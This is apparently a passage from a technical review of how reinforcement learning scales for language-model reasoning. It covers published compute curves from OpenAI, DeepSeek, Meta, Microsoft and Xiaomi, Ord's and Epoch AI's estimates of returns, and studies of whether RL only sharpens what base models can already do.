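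Bansal and colleagues also saved their early checkpoints from a single run, while its learning rate was still high. Qi and colleagues criticise this practice, which resembles Kaplan's mistake. It may make the early checkpoints look like weaker starting points than they needed to be.

Their results may also help explain the flat pass@16 curves in chess. On GSM8K, pass@32 fell when RL followed fine-tuning but rose when they applied RL directly to the pretrained model. Every chess model was fine-tuned before RL, so some of the lost coverage could come from combining the two stages. They also tried averaging the RL and fine-tuning updates within each step. This gave the best pass@32 of the recipes that used one worked solution per problem, so running the stages in a fixed order may not be the best way to use the budget.

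### Mid-training and the credit for reasoning

The gain from RL is the model's score after RL minus its score before, so it depends on what the model had already learned. Suppose a base model scores 10%, mid-training on worked reasoning raises it to 40%, and RL then raises it to 60%. RL has added 20 points. Now suppose RL applied directly to the base model would have reached only 15%. Measured from the base model, RL adds 5 points and mid-training adds the other 45. Each stage makes the other more effective, so there is no single correct way to divide the 50 points between them.

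More fine-tuning before RL can also reduce the apparent gain from RL. In the *EvoLM* experiments, RL added less when the model had made many passes over its fine-tuning examples, and also less when it had been fine-tuned on more examples. The same RL run can therefore appear less effective after heavy fine-tuning than after light fine-tuning, although the heavily fine-tuned model may be better overall.

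For current models, the score before RL is hard to interpret. Lambert calls mid-training crucial to scaling RL well, and thinks it is unclear whether a "true base model", with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists in public or inside the companies. A study that starts RL from a recent open "base" model may therefore start from one that has already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning. If the model then reasons at length after a few hundred steps of RL, the RL may have taught it to do so, or may only have made it do so more often.

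Many of those traces also come from models trained with RL. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning of the full R1. Lambert describes a newer method, used for DeepSeek V4 and others, in which developers use RL to train a separate specialist for each field, then train one final model to match the specialists' outputs. The final model gets much of its skill this way, so counting only its own RL stage misses the compute used to train the specialists.

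The same problem affects Ding and colleagues' comparison of RL with imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, because the training counted toward imitation did not include the RL that had trained DeepSeek-R1. A fair comparison would count some of the teacher's training toward the student's total, but a teacher can serve any number of students, and there is no agreed way to divide its training among them.

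## What AI companies have published and what outsiders infer

Most controlled experiments on RL use models that are small by AI companies' standards. For the largest models, the public evidence is a small set of company charts, several from product announcements. All show scores rising with training, but each lacks something needed to establish a scaling law.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, plotted o1's pass@1 on AIME against RL compute in one scatter plot and test-time compute in another. Both compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. In both plots, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining", but did not say what they were.

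When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported another tenfold increase in training compute and continued gains. A chart in the launch video plotted AIME accuracy for o1 and o3 on one curve, but the presenters did not explain the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argues that the axis probably measures RL compute alone. The earliest o1 point has about 10,000 times less compute than the final o3 point but still scores about 25%, which would be implausible if the axis included pretraining compute.

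If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims, the chart also leaves out a large early improvement, because GPT-4o scored about 9% on AIME and the chart's first point is much higher.

### Progress measured in steps

DeepSeek published much more about R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's average pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the run used about 5.3 million rollouts. It made 1.6 passes through its problems, compared with about ten in Khatri's longer runs.

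The only recipe change visible on the curve came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Accuracy and average answer length both jumped at that step. Because the accuracy gain was so sudden, it probably came from letting the model finish longer answers, not from new learning. A curve fitted to the earlier steps could not have predicted the jump.

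DeepSeek's figures suggest that Epoch AI's earlier estimate of R1's RL compute was probably several times too high. Epoch AI had estimated that the RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. The R1-Zero run would have generated only 0.21 trillion tokens even if every rollout had reached the length limit. By Lambert's count, RL for the full R1 used about 140,000 GPU-hours, or $280,000 at $2 per hour. Outsiders know less about OpenAI's models than they knew about R1.

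Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also measures RL training in steps. It reports log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems, and a smooth rise in accuracy on tasks left out of training. Meta takes the pass@16 curve as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less diverse. But that curve covers only problems the model had trained on. The chart for new tasks shows accuracy, not pass@16, so readers can't tell from it whether the model could solve a wider range of them in 16 attempts.

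Meta gives no conversion from steps to compute. This matters little if compute grows as a fixed power of the number of steps, because a straight line plotted against the log of steps is then also straight against the log of compute, with a different slope. For example, if compute grew with the square of the number of steps, the gain per tenfold increase in compute would be half the gain per tenfold increase in steps. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that compute grew roughly as a fixed power of steps in its own runs.

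Muse Spark's answers did not lengthen as steadily. Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again to score higher. If its training rollouts followed the same pattern, compute per step rose, fell and rose again, so a trend that is straight when plotted against steps would not be straight when plotted against compute.

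### Microsoft's long climb

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) is the most detailed account of a long RL run that a company has published. The model has 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. Microsoft kept text generated by language models out of its pretraining data as far as it could, and started RL from a model that had seen no reasoning traces from other models. That starting model is therefore a rare example of a true base model, a kind Lambert doubts still exists, though its mid-training emphasised science, mathematics and code.

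Microsoft trained three specialist models separately: one for STEM and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It describes "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". The charts for the STEM specialist show pass@1 on the 2025 AIME and on a hard subset of LiveCodeBench, averaged over three neighbouring checkpoints. The chart for the software specialist uses SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real software issues so that hidden tests pass.

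The recipe was GRPO with two changes that kept long runs stable. The first controlled entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When entropy fell below a target, the system raised the upper limit on ρ, the probability ratio in each update, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster, and it lowered the limit when entropy rose above the target. The second change capped ρ at 50 in every case. The usual formula has no cap when a token in a wrong rollout has become more probable, so a single token with an extreme ratio could dominate an update.

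The system selected problems based on how often the current model solved them. For each problem it first generated 16 rollouts, and continued only if between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. It then generated a full group of 128 and trained on the problem only if the pass rate was between 10% and 80%. The pool for the STEM specialist contained more than 5 million problems, about a hundred times as many as Khatri's team had, plus 160,000 programming problems.

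#### Longer answers and weaker penalties

Microsoft began with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and doubled it four times, to 128,000. This saved compute early on, when the model seldom needed long reasoning. But each increase also let the model use more test-time compute, so the curve reflects both what RL taught the model and the effect of longer answers.

Each doubling of the limit also halved the penalty for length. The system subtracted 0.25 × the problem's pass rate × (answer length ÷ the limit) from the reward. For an 8,000-token answer to a problem with a 50% pass rate, that gives:

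| Answer limit in tokens | Penalty, where a correct answer earns 1 |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.125 |
| 16,000 | 0.063 |
| 32,000 | 0.031 |
| 64,000 | 0.016 |
| 128,000 | none, because Microsoft removed the penalty |

So the same answer earned more reward later in the run. Microsoft also lowered the learning rate slightly at longer limits, because the model had changed by the time long rollouts finished.

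#### Restarts

Early in development, numerical mismatches between generation and updating sometimes built up until the run collapsed. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the collapse often didn't help, because the mismatches had already damaged the parameters many steps earlier.

Microsoft's solution was self-distillation. It collected roughly a million correct rollouts from the RL run, trained a fresh mid-trained model to imitate them, and continued RL from there. Rollouts from several strong checkpoints worked better than those from the last checkpoint alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Rollouts from very early checkpoints harmed the new model, and the damage took many RL steps to undo.

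Microsoft used the same method to change the base model partway through reinforcement learning. When a better pretrained or mid-trained version became available, the team trained it on the old model's rollouts and then continued reinforcement learning. One chart marks each self-distillation and each base version, and shows the collapses as sudden drops. Restarts due to collapse became rarer as the software improved.

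The result is a record of a development programme rather than a scaling law for a fixed recipe, because Microsoft changed the answer limit, the effective length penalty, the learning rate, the software and the base model during the climb. Some of the gains also came from pretraining outside the RL run.

Changes like these can produce a straight line even if every stage levels off. Suppose a model plateaus at 40% when its answers are limited to 8,000 tokens, and each doubling of that limit raises the plateau by 10 points. If a team doubles the limit each time its cumulative compute doubles, accuracy will rise by about 10 points per doubling of compute, which is log-linear. The line would continue only as long as the team kept finding changes that worked. Khatri's curve instead estimates how far one recipe will go if nobody changes it.

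#### The software climb and the final scores

Training the software specialist required tasks that a program could run and check. Microsoft started from 102 million public code contributions on GitHub. About 4.87 million passed the first filters and were linked to a reported issue. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these, and 265,617 passed all the checks. Microsoft also added STEM problems, which made the training run more stable and improved performance on software and tool use. The SWE-bench curve therefore reflects compute used on both kinds of task.

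Microsoft made the released model by fine-tuning one model on rollouts from all three specialists and then giving it a short final RL stage, so its scores are not the end points of these curves. It scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, 87.7% on LiveCodeBench and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified. On AIME and LiveCodeBench it could write up to 256,000 tokens, twice the longest limit used in RL.

Microsoft's largest RL job ran on 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips, 4,096 of which were used only to generate rollouts. Calculating the total compute would also require the length of the job. Microsoft's account is good evidence that RL can bring a model to a high level without training it on other models' reasoning, and that gains can continue for thousands of steps if engineers keep repairing and extending the run. It doesn't show how much another tenfold increase in compute would improve the model.

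### A curve in dollars

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) plots scores against the cumulative cost of RL in dollars, a more useful horizontal axis. The scores are from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, and are averaged over three attempts. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with 42 billion active parameters, rose from 58.4% to 72.6% for $2.6 million. The smaller Flash, with 15 billion, rose from 48.7% to 65.7% for $0.9 million. Each run roughly doubled the model's ratio of successes to failures.

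For Pro, generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost and updating the model for 43.5%. The other 12.7% went to grading, because Xiaomi used AI agents to compare the solutions within each group instead of relying only on tests.

Xiaomi's timeline covers 30 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, but each of Xiaomi's steps used about 25,000 rollouts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. One step therefore trained the model on around 3 billion tokens.

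Xiaomi changed its setup less during training than Microsoft did, although it adjusted the limits on ρ as entropy changed and restarted after hardware and software failures. Answers generally used more tokens as scores rose. The chart's dollar axis excludes the cost of pretraining and mid-training, which had already exposed the models to many examples of agents at work. Flash gained more points for less money, but Pro started almost ten points higher, and the chart doesn't include the cost of reaching that higher starting score.

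Xiaomi also tested whether the model had merely adapted to its training software. In a separate experiment, the company trained a model with four harnesses (programs that connect a model to its tools) and tested it with three others. Average pass@1 with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. The tasks came from the same benchmark, so the result shows transfer to new harnesses but not to new kinds of problems.

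### Amodei's claim

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel pointed out to Anthropic's chief executive that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while RL had no publicly known scaling law. Patel asked what the scaling hypothesis now was.

Amodei replied that his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that can keep scaling. On this view, RL is one more such objective. Amodei then said, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training."

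As evidence, he said that other companies had published log-linear curves for mathematics contests such as AIME, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern across "a wide variety of RL tasks". He gave no chart, slope, list of tasks or range of compute. Patel did not ask for any of these, and moved on to whether a model that could truly learn like a person would need so many training tasks.

Amodei has seen data that outsiders haven't, so his claim deserves some weight, especially the part about tasks beyond mathematics. But "the same scaling" could mean several things. In pretraining, loss follows a power law, which developers have used to predict the results of much larger runs. The AIME curves show accuracy rising with the logarithm of training compute, a pattern that also appears in the middle of an S-curve. Both trends can be regular and still differ in their returns or in how far they continue.

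### Ord's estimate

OpenAI's charts give enough information to roughly estimate the returns. Ord used them in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) to compare RL compute with test-time compute.

A later version of the o1 chart has relative numbers on its axes, and both plots cover about a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, AIME accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore raised accuracy about half as much. Going from 20% to 80% would take two tenfold increases in test-time compute but about four in RL compute, so Ord concludes that 10,000 times more RL compute matches 100 times more test-time compute. The exact multiple is sensitive to rounding, since at 33 points per hundredfold increase, the same 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more RL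 compute.

Ord then checked the slope against the o3 chart, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the o1 figure.

Another check compared finished models at different answer lengths. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. Three is roughly the square root of ten, as the two-to-one ratio predicts. GPT-5 had a similar threefold advantage over o3 on tests of software engineering and science. That would fit the ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so this comparison adds little evidence.

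The first two checks use training curves, which probably include gains from longer answers, since RL tends to make models write more. The third compares o1 and o3 at equal answer length. If much of RL's benefit comes from longer answers, as Ord argues, the training curves should show better returns than the equal-length comparison. They look about the same, which suggests that the chart readings are too rough to isolate the gains from longer answers.

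Ord bases the millionfold figure on the gains from GPT-1 through GPT-4, where each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Jones's work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson both suggest that matching the gain from 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute does, one GPT-sized gain takes six, or a million times more RL compute.

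Ord thinks scaling RL was still worthwhile at first because it started from almost no compute. If a tenfold increase in RL takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining, the total rises by only about a tenth. Amodei had made a similar point in January 2025, when he wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL was enough for huge gains. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from there would require five new data centres for every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two from RL before scaling it became expensive.

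The millionfold figure is much less well supported than the comparison of slopes. It depends on two exchange rates, one based partly on board games, and any error in either changes the number of tenfold increases in the estimate. If RL's slope were as steep as test-time compute's, the same argument would give a thousandfold increase instead.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that spending on test-time compute often seems more efficient than spending on RL for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking, and that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs.

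Epoch AI's main objection is that the data are thin. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers, and the charts cover one company and mostly one competition. The missing numbers are a smaller problem than Epoch AI suggests, because the slopes depend only on relative compute and Ord found a version of the o1 chart that shows it. The small number of tests is a more serious problem, because a log-linear slope changes along an S-curve. A benchmark on which the model was closer to its ceiling would have given a different exchange rate.

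Epoch AI also expects RL to have become more efficient since o1 and o3, when it was such a small share of total cost that OpenAI had little reason to optimise it. It cites ScaleRL, whose curve was more than twice as steep as that of a basic GRPO recipe. If the slope in Ord's estimate doubled, a 60-point gain would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times more. But the basic recipe in Khatri's comparison was fragile, and the early company runs may have had less room for improvement.

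In response to concerns about the cost of longer answers, Epoch AI argues that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. This makes Ord's cost problem more temporary for users who can wait, but it doesn't make the next increase in RL compute any cheaper.

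#### Checking against the 2026 curves

The table compares Xiaomi's runs with Ord's readings as a rough test of whether returns have improved. The odds column makes scores at different levels easier to compare, since a ten-point gain means more near 90% than near 50%.

| Curve | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
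| o1, test-time compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 4.0 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 2.0 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, RL | about 30 times | 48.7% to 65.7% | 11.5 | 1.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, RL | about 30 times | 58.4% to 72.6% | 9.6 | 1.5 |

The Xiaomi rows are based on the assumption that the starting score still held after the first of the 30 steps. If it held until the third step, each tenfold increase would add 17 points for Flash and 14 for Pro, and roughly double the odds. Under either assumption, the returns are similar to OpenAI's or lower. The comparison is crude, because DeepSWE tests long software tasks and AIME tests short mathematics problems. Testing Epoch AI's claim about efficiency would require an old and a new recipe plotted on the same axes, which no company has published.

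The costs fit Ord's account fairly well. Pretraining Pro on 30 trillion tokens took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which would cost $12 million to $28 million under Denain and Wu's assumptions. Xiaomi could therefore increase its RL spending tenfold before it roughly matched the cost of pretraining, but the next tenfold increase would cost $260 million. Beam had already passed that point, and ten times more RL would multiply the GPU-hours of its two main stages by almost seven. Reflection's report of no plateau is consistent with this because a log-linear curve can keep rising while each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last.

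The evidence on answer length is mixed. R1-Zero's jump, Microsoft's rising limits and Xiaomi's growing token counts support Ord's view that RL gains come with longer answers, but Muse Spark's temporary shift to shorter answers is a partial exception.

Epoch AI's remaining objection is that RL may let a model complete tasks, such as long software tasks, that it could not have completed before with any amount of test-time compute. Measuring slopes more accurately can't settle this objection. If extra thinking and extra attempts can't raise a model's score above 60%, an improvement to 80% from RL can't be expressed as a multiple of test-time compute. Ord's 100-to-10,000 comparison uses AIME, where more thinking alone raised o1's score to 80%, so it can't show how much RL helps on tasks where more thinking fails.

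## Does reinforcement learning make better use of existing knowledge?

Epoch AI's last objection to Ord depends on RL enabling models to do tasks they couldn't do before. A widely held account of RL implies that this rarely happens. On this account, the base model can already produce the correct solutions, and RL makes it produce them more often.

### Better odds on the same solutions

An idealised form of RL works exactly this way. Suppose training takes every possible rollout into account and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the model has a chance w of writing a correct solution to a problem, its chance after training is

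w × g / (w × g + 1 − w)

where g is larger than 1 and grows as the penalty weakens, as Zhou explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). Training multiplies the odds of success by g. With g = 100, a 1% chance becomes 50% and a 0.01% chance becomes 1%, but a chance of zero stays at zero.

RL's effect on benchmarks depends on what happens to the hardest problems. On a two-problem test, for example, the base model might solve one problem 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. RL might then raise the first rate to 90% and leave the second unchanged or lower it.

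| | Base model | After RL, second problem still at 2% | After RL, second problem at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 11% | 46% | 45% |
| Pass@16 | 62% | 64% | 51% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 61% |

Pass@1 roughly quadruples in both cases. If the second problem stays at 2%, coverage at 256 attempts doesn't change. If it falls to 0.1%, the base model has higher coverage from nine attempts onwards. The idealised formula can't produce the result in the last column, because it never lowers the chance of solving a problem.

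### Base models that catch up

Results from real models often resemble the last column. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared published RL models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested both sets of models on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, and ran similar tests on coding and on problems with images.

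The RL models scored higher than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

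Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the coverage loss came after step 150, when accuracy on new problems had nearly stopped rising. By step 450, the run had gone through its training problems about 29 times, so some of the loss may be overfitting. Three of the six RL algorithms that the team compared showed no loss on the same test, with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's.

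The run was also small, at about 460,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. Later work such as ProRL examined this question.

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Unlike the RL-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation gives a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher, while RL stays within what the base model can do. But DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and had itself been trained with RL, so the comparison shows only that a small model didn't learn through its own exploration what such a teacher could supply.

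### How rare solutions disappear

Zhou argues that coverage is lost because most small groups of rollouts on a hard problem contain no success, so the model learns nothing about the problem from them. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same parameters and can make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer. Once they are so rare that no rollout finds one, RL can't reinforce them.

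To test this, Zhou changed GRPO so that it first draws eight attempts at each problem from the base model. If at least one succeeds, training goes ahead as usual. If none does, the update only keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B, this gave both higher pass@1 and higher coverage than ordinary GRPO. At least part of the lost coverage therefore comes from a fixable flaw in the training recipe. Yue and colleagues saw a hint of this when they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, which improved pass@128, although the base model still scored higher.

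### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that luck explains much of the base models' success at large k.

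Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) and the answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. Wen's team compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue's team had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed well ahead on two years of AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

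They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions reason correctly, and that these reach the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed solutions reach it 30% of the time. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, the mean reward is 0.42. The average advantage is then +0.48 for correct reasoning and −0.12 for flawed reasoning, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, though a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets an advantage of +0.58. In the team's training run, nearly all answers to the easier training problems were right after 180 steps, but a substantial share of the reasoning behind them was still wrong.

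Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had 25 such problems and produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. On AIME, it produced valid solutions to five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They found the same crossover in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

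These checks are small, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes are genuine. Wen's results suggest that many others aren't, at least on AIME. Neither finding refutes the view that RL makes better use of existing knowledge. In Wen's derivation, RL raises the probability of correct reasoning that the model already sometimes produces.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, offer a measure that doesn't need a judge. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

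pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Every value of τ counts equally at k = 1, but at k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on values below 1%, so the score mostly reflects problems the model almost never solves. On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, the base model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts.

Whether RL widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends on how reliably the model must solve a problem for it to count. When the threshold is higher, RL can widen the range. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the share that a Qwen model solved at least 20% of the time from 15% to 23%, and the share it solved at least 80% of the time from 1% to 12%.

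### Gains from random rewards

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might improve a model's performance. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues tried the extreme case by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

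Random rewards push each behaviour up about as often as down, so something else must have favoured the better answers. Shao's team points to clipping, which limits how far each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100%, but a token at 10% can rise only to 12%. Common habits can therefore become more common. In Qwen2.5-Math, one common habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which tends to go with correct answers.

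Contamination is another possible explanation, since the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that contamination is the cause, because its training data came from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. That doesn't rule out memorised test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family gain. The review treats the question as open.

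The prompt also seems to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. An instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

Experiments with random rewards show that a large benchmark gain doesn't prove that a model learned from its rewards. Much of the research on RL uses Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, so those results need support from tests on other model families and newer problems.

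### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains without training or rewards. Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A leads to ten equally likely answers, and B leads to one. Raising the probabilities of the first words to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 increases A's probability to 84%. Doing the same with complete answers increases B's to more than 99%,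 because B's single answer starts with a probability of 40% and each of A's starts with 6%.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the base model's probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. Karan and Du report single-attempt accuracy on par with RL and sometimes better. A later method, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. On these tests, the answers the base model already favours tend to be right, and RL may do little more than make those answers more likely.

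### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested that idea on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they intervened on the base model to see how much of the gain they could recover.

Karan and Du's method recovered 18% to 27% of RL's gain on MATH-500 across three base models, but brought no consistent gain on AIME. It also made long answers less reliable. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses ended in repetition. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so these results don't rule out better performance with a higher limit or a better sampler.

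Next, the team ran the base and RL models side by side and compared their most likely tokens at each step. If the two agreed, the base model sampled the next token. If they differed, the team used the RL model's choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, yet these replacements recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
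| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The RL model usually began with "Alright", and starting the base model with that word recovered 35% of the gain. This estimate is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The later replacements mattered more, adding 5.2 points beyond the opening. Using the base model's top token at the same positions added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit from the later replacements came from the RL model's choice of tokens.

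The RL model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by fixed rules halved the base model's accuracy. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording or content, and less than 3% were pauses or other reflective words.

The average answer in this experiment had 6,217 tokens, so four per cent meant that the RL model made about 250 choices in each one. Each choice also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards. These answers were nearly as long as the RL model's own and almost twice as long as the base model's.

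This also weakens one of Yue's arguments. Yue and colleagues measured the average per-token probability that the base model assigned to the RL model's answers to two AIME problems, and found them as probable as the base model's own likelier answers. But an average can hide a few decisive tokens. If 40 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each become ten times less probable, perplexity, the usual per-token measure, rises by only about 10%, while the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of 10^40.

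Mixing the models token by token also kept more variety. At 256 attempts, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the problems, while the mixture solved 67.5%. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, in proportions that matched the mixture's pass@1, gave only 61.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model is less certain. The comparison also equalizes attempts rather than compute, and the mixture runs both models for every token. Still, the RL model had learned useful choices that didn't show up in its own pass@256.

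The results fit the idea that RL improves a model's timing in using abilities it already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write the answers, guided by heuristics from a trained reasoning model. The heuristics drew on the base model's existing mechanisms. This recovered about 76% of the performance for RL-trained models, but the results for distilled models were very different. The failure of Zhang's rules doesn't contradict this idea, because a fixed rule inserts "Wait" whether or not the reasoning needs a check.

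Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that became active only after training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO activated relatively few, many of which later became inactive, while distillation and imitation added many that lasted. But switching off the new heads in one distilled model raised its 2024 AIME score from 40% to 53%, so the method doesn't reliably identify the parts responsible for better reasoning.

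### Fewer strategies, some of them unseen

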